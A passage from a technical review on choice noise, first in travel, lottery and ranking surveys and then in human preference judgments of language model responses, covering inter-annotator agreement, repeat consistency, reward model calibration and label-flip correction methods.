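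Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, add a second objection. Fiebig and colleagues didn't apply the multiplier to the constants that represent an option's general appeal, partly because the estimates tended to become extremely large when they did. A noisier person should respond less to everything in the systematic utility, including the constants, so a multiplier that leaves them out isn't a noise scale.

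Hess and Train allow only a weak conclusion about noise. An analyst can fit a model with unrestricted correlations between tastes, then test whether the correlations have the pattern that a multiplier alone would create. If the test doesn't reject that pattern, the cause could be differences in noise or tastes that happen to be correlated in the same way. The answer also seems to vary between data sets. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior (replication data)*, report that no model they compared dominated the rest. Several, including the one with both a multiplier and normal tastes, typically beat the one with normal tastes alone.

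The dispute doesn't change the finding that people differ greatly in how predictable they are. Some of the pizza customers always chose according to one feature, while others made choices that no feature in the survey explained. This second group may have been inconsistent, indifferent to pizza or interested in something the survey left out. Which of these is true matters a lot for deciding whose judgment to trust, but not for forecasting choices.

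Researchers need information from outside the choices to separate these explanations. Hess and Rose recommend linking the noise scale to measured characteristics of the person or the task, or combining the choices with a separate measure of how engaged each respondent was. They warn that even these methods can accidentally pick up differences in taste.

The dispute also matters for explaining why the London data have heavy tails. Krueger and colleagues say it is futile to try to capture erratic choices with a random multiplier, for the reasons Hess and his co-authors give. In a 2021 revision of their study, they let tastes vary between people and found that the heavy-tailed models still did better than the probit. Differences in taste, such as some people's keenness on cycling, therefore probably don't explain all of the surprising choices in London.

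### More options, more features

Several researchers have linked the noise scale to how hard a choice is. In 2001, Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz measured difficulty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance of choosing option i. Entropy is 0.33 when one of two options has a 90% chance, 0.69 when the two are equally likely, and 1.39 with four equally likely options. They let the noise scale depend on entropy and found that complexity affected people's choices beyond what a constant noise scale would predict.

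With two options, entropy depends only on the utility gap if the analyst calculates it from the same utilities. Letting the noise scale vary with entropy then only replaces the logistic curve with another function of the gap, so we can't tell from the data whether people find close choices confusing or the link function has a different shape.

In 2002, J. R. DeShazo and German Fermo counted features of the task, such as the number of options and attributes, and found that both the amount of information and its arrangement affected how consistently people chose. Fiebig and colleagues had little success explaining the noise scale with similar measures. However, each of their surveys kept the number of options and attributes fixed, so the measures could vary little within a survey.

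Their results do allow a comparison between surveys. The pizza and holiday surveys each had an eight-feature version and a sixteen-feature version that included the original eight. The next table shows the larger logit weights.

| Feature | Weight with 8 features | Weight with 16 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday: price | −0.16 | −0.16 | 1.00 |
| Holiday: length of stay | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
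| Holiday: meals included | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Holiday: four-star hotel | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Pizza: price | −0.16 | −0.17 | 1.06 |
| Pizza: fresh ingredients | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Pizza: steaming hot | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Longer descriptions shrink the weights on quality by about a quarter for holidays and a half for pizzas, but they don't shrink the weight on price. For pizzas, the difference between price and the other features is far larger than the standard errors. Added noise alone would have shrunk all the weights by the same factor. One plausible explanation is that people given a long list of features keep looking at the price and give less attention to each of the others.

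Different people answered the two versions, and the longer version also asked for 32 choices instead of 16, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. It still shows why an analyst should check whether the weights differ by a common factor before interpreting smaller weights as more noise.

### Learning, fatigue and delay

People may choose more consistently as they get used to a survey, or less consistently as they tire of it. Bradley and Daly looked for fatigue in a Dutch survey of paired choices by estimating separate noise scales for choices at different points in the sequence. The noise increased with the number of choices people had already made.

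That result became the standard reference for keeping surveys short, but it came from one data set. Daly returned to the question with Stephane Hess and David Hensher in *Not Bored Yet* (2012), which examined several newer surveys and found no clear upward trend in noise over the course of any of them. Allowing the noise scale to change from task to task made little or no difference to the main results. The weights on particular features did change between tasks, which could look like a change in noise in a fatigue test based on only one or two features.

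The two charge card surveys in Fiebig and colleagues' collection also show no obvious fatigue. The same 827 people first made four choices among three options, then four choices among four. Their logit weights on the card's features were about 16% larger overall in the second set, although most of the individual differences were within sampling error. People therefore seem to have chosen at least as consistently later on, even with an extra option. But eight choices are too few to show much about someone who makes hundreds in a day.

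*Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* analyzes a Dutch survey with a model that lets the noise scale vary with the type of task and its place in the sequence. The noise scale excludes personal characteristics so that noise from the task isn't confused with differences between people.

Noise may also grow when people choose for the future. Suppose a person's utilities for three snacks are 2, 1 and 0. With a noise scale of 1, the logit model gives choice probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and two independent choices match 51% of the time. If the noise scale doubles when the person chooses for next week, the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%, and two independent choices match 39% of the time. An observer might conclude that the person likes more variety when planning ahead, even though their tastes haven't changed.

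Linda Salisbury and Fred Feinberg tested this explanation in a 2010 paper, *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research*. Their experiment was designed to separate noise from other reasons for varied choices, such as wanting to keep one's options open. Their results suggest that noise differs between brands and is larger for choices about the future. Once the model allowed for these differences, adding a taste for variety didn't improve it.

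### Are lower ranks noisier?

When people rank many options, they may think carefully about the best ones and hurry through the rest. Analysts can treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best remaining option each time, and estimate a separate noise scale for each choice. Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud did this in 1987 and found that noise increased down the ranking.

Bradley and Daly repeated the test with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. Each commuter ranked nine cards by placing them along a metre stick, with the best possible service at one end and the worst at the other. In three separate exercises, the cards described service levels, bus stops and vehicles.

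The first three columns of results below show how much the utility weights shrink at each step, compared with the choice of the best card. A factor of 0.25 means the noise scale is four times as large. The last two columns are calculations for people whose noise has the same non-Gumbel distribution for every card and step.

| Step | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles | Equal normal errors | Equal mirror-image Gumbel errors |
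|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Allowing for these factors improved the log-likelihood by 69 to 117 points with seven extra parameters. It also changed the estimated tastes. Avoiding a change of bus was worth about as much as a 20% cut in travel time with equal noise at every step, but more than twice as much with separate noise scales.

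The utility weights changed down the ranking, as did the noise. Giving each step its own weights improved the fit by a further 108 to 180 points, so the steps fail the first part of Swait and Louviere's test. Moshe Ben-Akiva and colleagues also found that the weights differed between ranks.

Jin Yan and Hong Il Yoo later objected that the whole pattern can come from using the wrong error distribution. In the earlier example with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, mirror-image Gumbel errors put A first in 61.7% of rankings, second in 22.7% and last in 15.5%. A logit fitted to the first choices estimates A's lead as

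$$\ln\frac{61.7}{38.3/2} = 1.17$$

A logit fitted to the second choices, in the rankings where A didn't come first, estimates it as

$$\ln\frac{22.7}{15.5} = 0.38$$

The weight shrinks to about a third, although nobody has become less careful.

The calculations for nine cards assume small utility gaps. For normal errors, the estimated weight at each step is then proportional to the error ranked at that step minus the average of the errors ranked below it. The largest of nine standard normal errors averages 1.49 and the other eight average −0.19, a difference of 1.67. At the last step, the two remaining errors average −0.93 and −1.49, a difference of 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 1.67 gives the factor of 0.33.

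Bradley and Daly had checked their method on simulated rankings with equal noise, and the weights didn't shrink. But they drew the simulated errors from a Gumbel distribution, the only distribution for which the method works as intended. The check therefore rules out a software fault but not Yan and Yoo's explanation.

Equal normal errors could produce much of the decline among the Stockholm commuters, and left-skewed errors could produce even more. The comparison is rough, because the real utility gaps weren't small and people's tastes differed. A better test would be to ask each person to choose the best card from small sets drawn at random. If people are careless only with options they dislike, their choices should be noisier in sets of poor cards than in sets of good ones with the same utility gaps. If the error distribution caused the apparent decline, choices should be equally noisy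 in both kinds of set.

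## How consistent are people who rate language model outputs?

Two people who judge the same pair of language model responses usually agree more often than chance would predict, but far from always. The same person can also choose differently the second time. In the most direct test so far, participants who saw a pair again after three days chose the same response in 68% of comparisons. Only ten people took part, though, and few preference data sets include repeated judgments, so researchers know much less about how inconsistent annotators are than about how inconsistent people are when choosing between lotteries.

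### How researchers collect the ratings

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a professional annotation procedure. An annotator reads a conversation and two responses from different models, marks one as slightly better, better or much better, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. The annotator can reject both responses but can't mark a tie. Three to five people judge each pair independently. Over 6,400 people took part, and those who judged scientific tasks needed a relevant degree. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

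In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), members of the public earned $14 an hour comparing responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They could answer "about the same", and did so in 148 (18%) of the 821 judgments that passed the quality checks.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a data set in which people pick the best of four responses, which in principle reveals more about the errors than a choice between two. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In two earlier public data sets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so they can't show how often people disagree.

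### Removing agreement by chance

Two people who ignored the responses would still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person answered at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

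Correcting for chance agreement can matter a lot. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judged how AI agents handled private information. They agreed in 75.8% of cases on whether a response left out something it needed. But they marked only 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, so random answers in those proportions would agree 72.4% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Kappa is therefore only 0.12. The annotators agreed only slightly more often, 78.1% of the time, when they chose the better of two responses, but kappa was 0.61 because their answers were more evenly spread.

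Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Kappa is 0 because their 99.5% agreement is what chance would produce given how often each accepted items. One rejection is too few to tell whether the two would reject the same items.

For ratings with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa. The quadratic version divides the average squared distance between two people's answers by the average squared distance expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. Choosing opposite sides therefore lowers kappa much more than mixing up "better" and "much better". Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing answers.

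The wording of the instructions can affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed the task was the same.

### How often annotators agree

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured agreement in two data sets from that year, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, before disagreements were filtered out. The table compares them with more recent data, including 120 pairs of answers from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026).

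| Data | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | 12,000 | 3–5 | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | 120 | 5 | Alpha | 0.47 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 1,350 | 2.6 on average | Kappa | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer3, filtered | 40,476 | 3 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

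The HelpSteer3 figure isn't comparable with the others because the data were filtered for agreement. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. If five people chose a side by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so this kind of filter can produce high agreement from noise. The same filter gives a weighted kappa of 0.88 for HelpSteer2, compared with 0.39 in the unfiltered data. Part of that difference may come from the task, since the 0.39 is based on separate ratings of the two responses and the 0.88 on direct comparisons.

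The filter also makes it hard to compare types of task. Within HelpSteer3, weighted kappa is 0.90 for general requests and code, 0.89 for science, and 0.86 for languages other than English. A different company managed the multilingual annotators, who more often gave answers near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

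Ties account for much of the disagreement among the five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. These figures leave out a sixth annotator, who agreed less with the rest. Agreement seems to be lower for open-ended work. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.24 for choices between research proposals.

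Some studies report raw agreement, which is easy to misread because people choosing at random would also often agree. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, report that on average 63% of annotators sided with the majority in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in an older set of Reddit summaries. Four people tossing coins would average 69%, so the MultiPref figure presumably depends on how they counted ties. The summaries had an average of 7.6 annotators each, for which coin tosses would give about 65%, so people clearly agreed more than by chance.

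In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study, all three assigned readers gave the same verdict on 214 of 652 responses. If each verdict was a choice between two answers, all three would have agreed on about 163 by chance.

Public arenas are websites where users type a request and vote between responses from two anonymous models. They normally record one vote per pair of responses, so researchers can't measure agreement directly, but they can calculate a minimum from how predictable the votes are. In *DualEval* (2026), a company's reward model predicted the winner in 87.5% of 120 votes on maths and in 72–74% of votes on coding, general and other requests. A predictor does best, on average, by naming the response that most voters would choose. Unless the model had seen these votes in training, two voters would therefore agree on at least 78% of the maths pairs and about 60% of the others,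 subject to sampling error. These minimums exclude ties.

The calculation gives no maximum, because a reward model can fail for reasons unrelated to the voters. On the same coding votes, a public reward model was right 57% of the time, and the company's was right 74% of the time.

### Does a stronger preference mean more agreement?

If annotators report a strong preference when the utility gap is large relative to the noise, other people should agree with that preference more often. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser tested this on part of HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They set aside one annotator's answer at a time and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response.

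| Average strength reported by the others | Answers set aside | Same side as the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the result holds only where the remaining annotators agree. A more serious problem is that the filter guarantees the two rates of 100%. It leaves at most three answers per pair. If two of them average 2 or more on one side, a third answer on the other side would differ from one of them by at least three points, and Wang and colleagues would have dropped the pair. The test therefore shows very little about whether stronger preferences are more reliable, though the unfiltered answers could show this.

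*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a better but much smaller test, based on what people chose when they saw a pair again. When participants had first called a response "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

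### How often people repeat their own judgments

These repeat comparisons are also the main evidence on inconsistency within a person. The ten participants couldn't see their earlier choices, and the stored responses hadn't changed. Participants chose the same side as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 79%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people.

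If every pair were equally hard and the two answers were independent, a consistency rate of 68% would mean that people picked their preferred response 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The failure rate of 32% is slightly above the 15–30% switching rates common in lottery experiments, but some of the 24 failures may have been ties on the second occasion rather than reversals. Near-identical responses probably don't explain the low consistency, because the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

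Carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless answer as a coin toss, which makes it a lapse in the sense used earlier. If people otherwise never changed their minds and lapsed with probability λ, they would repeat an answer with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-\lambda)^2}{2}$$

A rate of 68% would then require lapses in 40% of answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some of the pairs were identical. They gave identical pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments and the next highest score in the other two. With so few checks, a lapse rate of up to about 10% is still possible, but 40% would be very surprising. The comparison is rough because the annotators and the task were different.

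Liu and colleagues propose asking annotators to relabel a random part of their work as a quality check. This avoids penalising people for unusual tastes, since it compares them only with themselves. However, a careful annotator who gets many closely matched pairs will also reverse their choices often.

With enough repeat data, researchers could separate inconsistency within a person from disagreement between people. In the notation of *Judging with Confidence* (2025), annotator h picks response B from a given pair with probability $p_h$. Let p be the average of $p_h$ across annotators and v its variance. Two different people disagree with probability

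$$2p(1-p)$$

while one person who judges the pair twice changes sides with probability

$$2p(1-p) - 2v$$

The difference, 2v, comes from lasting differences between people. The same subtraction works for averages over many pairs. Suppose two people disagree on 35% of pairs.

| How often one person changes sides | Disagreement due to inconsistency | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
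| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 29% | 71% |
| 20% | 57% | 43% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |

The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer and that their tastes don't change in between. It also needs both rates for the same pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't provide both because each participant judged responses to their own questions. Borrowing the disagreement rate from *PrivacyAlign* doesn't work either. People there disagreed with each other in 22% of cases, which is less often than participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat their own choices. That would be impossible if the pairs were the same.

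Adding more annotators without repeating any judgments wouldn't solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares.

A related task, rating how similar two responses are, gives some idea of what repeat data might show. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave highly stable similarity ratings when they saw pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Yet agreement between annotators was modest, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Much of the disagreement on this task therefore seems to come from lasting differences between annotators.

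In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54. The researchers attribute the changes to the annotator becoming more critical, not to ambiguous images. If they are right, modeling the changes as random noise would miss a change in taste.

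### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sampled these pairs and assigned possible causes to them, often more than one per pair.

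| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The causes they propose are plausible, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. When two responses differ in length, raters might disagree because they have firm, opposite tastes or because they are all unsure. Both cases would get the same label, and only repeated judgments from the same raters could distinguish them. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another when assigning the labels, with a kappa of about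 0.59.

How annotators read suggests that hesitation plays some part in their disagreements. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses before choosing. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, while those who re-read text agreed more often. This fits a model in which close pairs produce more disagreement, although confusing responses could cause the same pattern.

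Raters' values also affect their choices, at least when the responses express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each everyday request, respondents chose among three responses written to express different values and one ordinary model response. Preferences varied widely within every country, for example between traditional and secular answers.

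Much of this variation would not appear in ordinary preference data. When the researchers drew four responses from a single model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. Annotators can't disagree about responses they never see, so high agreement on such pairs doesn't show that people have similar values.

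Annotators cite substance more often than style when they explain their preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify their written justifications. About 90% mentioned factors close to the qualities in the guidelines, such as helpfulness and correctness, while only 5.9% mentioned style. But the guidelines told annotators to focus on substance, so they may have left out other reasons. The classification also included pairs on which everyone agreed, where style may matter less.

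### Position and length

People don't seem to favour a response much just because it comes first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no significant preference for either position (p = 0.593). In HelpSteer3, the average rating was −0.003 on the scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers favour the first response.

For code, the average was −0.128, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.9 but, with 8,857 pairs, too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have appeared first slightly more often. An average near zero could also occur if some people favor the first response and others favor the second. Showing each person the same pair in both orders would reveal this.

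The evidence on length is less clear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators tended to prefer longer responses, but their own analysis suggests that people often differ in how much detail they want. Longer responses also tend to contain more information, so measuring the effect of length would require comparing responses that differ only in length.

### Do reward models predict how often people choose each response?

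A reward model is well calibrated if people choose a response 80% of the time when the model gives it an 80% chance. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average prediction and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of people who chose as predicted. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every comparison in both directions, so its version can't detect a preference for the first position.

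Grouping is necessary because a few votes give only a rough estimate for a single pair. If 70% of all annotators would choose A, the share choosing A in a random sample of four has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) comes closest to testing the logistic curve against human choices. It plotted how often people chose the higher-scored response against the size of the score gap. For a model trained only on helpfulness judgments, the results followed the logistic curve very closely. A model trained on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning people chose the higher-scored response a little more often than it predicted. Heavy tails would tend to produce the opposite error at large gaps.

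But a flexible reward model can be well calibrated even if the noise isn't logistic, because training can adjust its scores to offset a wrong link function. Similarly, a curved utility function can have the same effect as a different error distribution.

Reward models can also be too confident when annotators are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Skywork, a large public reward model, on MultiPref. When most annotators rated the two responses as tied, Skywork gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% when no annotator rejected the majority's choice. Their own smaller model averaged 66% on the ties after training on majority votes and 58% after training on every annotator's answer.

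Some of this difference is expected, because majority votes remove noise. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a majority of three will prefer A 78% of the time. If 90% prefer A, the majority will do so 97% of the time. Taking the majority multiplies the log-odds of preferring A by 1.5 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. So even if every annotator followed the logistic curve exactly, the majority votes would follow a different curve with thinner tails.

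*CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates a reward model gave language models with the rates expected from their Elo scores, which summarise each model's record in public votes on Chatbot Arena. It found that the reward model overvalued some language models. Because the standard Elo formula assumes a logistic curve, the comparison can reveal bias towards particular models but can't test whether people's votes follow that curve.

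The adding-up check described earlier would be a real test, but it needs comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt. The training data that Khorasani and colleagues took from HelpSteer3 cover 22,756 prompts, but only one of those prompts has comparisons that form a closed loop, such as A against B, B against C and A against C. Their HelpSteer2 data contain no such loops.

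## Which findings carry over to annotators?

Lapses carry over to annotators, and noise that differs between prompts and between people probably does too. We have much less reason to expect asymmetric choice curves, because annotators usually compare two unlabelled texts in random order. It is still unclear whether annotators' noise has heavy tails once we allow for lapses.

Annotation differs from travel and lottery choices in ways that affect which findings carry over. A response has no measured features like a fare or a travel time, so the analyst has to estimate the utility gaps from the same choices used to estimate the noise. Annotators' choices don't affect their own money or travel. Many prompts have only one comparison, and training data usually pool the choices of many people.

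### Lapses and heavy tails

In lottery experiments, people lapsed even though a careless answer could cost them money. Annotators who earn an hourly wage have less reason to be careful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because they were incomplete, came with a failed attention check or looked otherwise abnormal. Not all of these were lapses, but the number suggests unfiltered annotations contain a fair amount of careless work.

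*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model responses in several languages, gives a rough upper limit on how often annotators lapse. It repeated 10% of its pairs with the two options swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Even if lapses caused every change, people lapsed in at most about 11% of answers. Individuals could have lapsed more often if each verdict combined several people's votes.

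This is much more consistent than the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. One likely reason is that *PARIKSHA* compared different language models, some of which produced gibberish, while the same model wrote both responses in the other study. People may also have remembered their answers better in *PARIKSHA* than they did after three days in the other study.

Whether heavy tails carry over is harder to assess. In London they appeared mainly for cycling, a rare choice that depended on things the survey didn't measure. Annotators' choices also depend on unmeasured things, such as a dislike of bullet points. But two responses from similar models are often close in quality, and the logistic and heavy-tailed curves are nearly the same when the quality gap is small. Ordinary preference data may therefore contain few of the choices needed to tell the curves apart.

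Pooling is also a problem because a population with two different noise scales can look heavy-tailed even if each person follows a logit. An excess of surprising choices in pooled annotations would therefore be weak evidence about any individual annotator.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that analysts usually prefer the logistic to the normal curve, partly because its heavier tails fit real data better. It cites earlier work on paired comparisons for this, rather than a test on annotators. The closest thing to such a test is still the 2022 comparison of score gaps with human choices. The choices followed the logistic curve closely, but a flexible reward model could have compensated for a wrong curve.

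Scores for single responses do show some very large errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in the PRISM data set who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and the average difference was 35. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

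These cases were selected for their large differences, so they can't show how common such errors are. Scores can also vary more than choices do. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher on a good day will look inconsistent but still prefer the same response in every pair.

Some researchers now build lapses into the model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) mixes a fair coin toss with the Bradley–Terry curve, as in the earlier lapse model. However, it describes language models' own choices, so its estimates don't measure how often people lapse.

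### Models that allow flipped labels

A related approach assumes that annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry model, but that some of their choices are recorded the wrong way round, like the recording mistakes described earlier. If the chance of a flip, ε, is the same for every pair, this is the lapse model again. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets ε differ between pairs. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and their rewards.

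FA-DPO gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. With a flip rate of 10%, a label with a model probability of 1% has about a fourteenth of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO. If the estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, the method trains on the opposite label. Both adjustments are useful if the label is a mistake, but if the annotator noticed something the model doesn't capture, they discount or reverse a correct label.

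Letting ε depend on the reward gap also makes flipped labels hard to distinguish from a different link function. At a gap of 5, the Cauchy curve from the first section predicts that people choose the worse option about 7% of the time. A logit with a 6.5% flip rate at that gap predicts the same rate of worse choices.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO mostly on labels they had flipped themselves. The table shows how often a small language model then ranked the two responses correctly in test pairs with unflipped labels.

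| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH-Golden, DPO | HH-Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO's performance hardly drops as more preference labels are flipped, but the test made the flipped labels easy to find. The test used a logistic formula based on features such as length to select which pairs to flip, and FA-DPO used a logistic formula based on length to detect them. Annotators' real mistakes may not follow such a formula.

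Neither data set tests mistakes in human choices either. The UltraFeedback labels come from an AI model's ratings. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), which tests another correction method, HH-Golden replaces the responses people preferred with higher-quality ones. This probably explains why even plain DPO gets almost 99% of HH-Golden's unflipped test pairs right.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports a test on human labels. The researchers trained a model on two sets of human choices, then reversed the labels that differed from the model's predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (conversations) and 20% in TL;DR (summaries). They then used DPO to train a language model on each dataset, with and without the reversals, and compared each result with the same model before DPO.

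| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Disputed labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers conclude that reversing the labels corrected more mistakes than it introduced. The higher win rates fit this conclusion, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the disputed labels came from people with minority tastes. Reversing those labels would raise win rates with any judge who shares the majority's tastes.

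Careless answers can't plausibly explain all the disputed labels. Annotators would have had to answer half the pairs at random to reverse 25% of the labels. Many of the disputes probably come from close comparisons, differences in taste or mistakes by the model.

### Asymmetry in a shuffled pair

Two responses shown in random order are like the unlabelled flats described earlier, so their choice curve can be asymmetric only if something besides their utilities distinguishes them. The main candidates are their positions and unequal errors.

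*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position. If the first response leads by d and b is the advantage of being first, then in its simplest form

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}$$

When b is 1, the first response wins 73% of the time if both are equally good, 95% if it leads by 2 and 27% if it trails by 2. A lead of 2 therefore raises its win rate by 22 percentage points, while a deficit of 2 lowers it by 46.

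The asymmetry disappears if the analyst ignores the order and each response is equally likely to come first. The better of two responses with a gap of 2 then wins 84% of the time, and the position effect only flattens the curve, as extra noise would.

Actual position effects seem much smaller. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, which corresponds to a b of about −0.1 for closely matched responses. Even this may not be a position effect, because stronger models may have written the second response more often. The high consistency in *PARIKSHA* also suggests a small effect, since people who chose by position would have changed their verdict when the options switched places.

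Unequal errors could also create asymmetry. Suppose each pair has a long and a short response, with Gumbel errors, and the long response's error has twice the scale of the short one's. If the long response starts with a 50% chance of being chosen, raising its utility by 2 increases that chance to 80%, while lowering it by 2 reduces it to only 24%. An analyst would see this asymmetry only by plotting the choices as long versus short, because shuffling the responses into first and second position mixes the two sides of the curve.

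Some annotation data do have a natural label. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only one response in each pair drew on the participant's stored memories. Personal details might delight some people and annoy others, which would make the error on that response larger. With 821 judgments, though, a subtle difference in the shape of the curve would be hard to measure.

The evidence for skewed errors on longer menus might carry over more easily because it doesn't depend on labels. The Community Alignment dataset, in which people choose the best of four responses, has the right format for a test, but researchers would also need choices between pairs of the same responses.

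### A noise scale for each prompt

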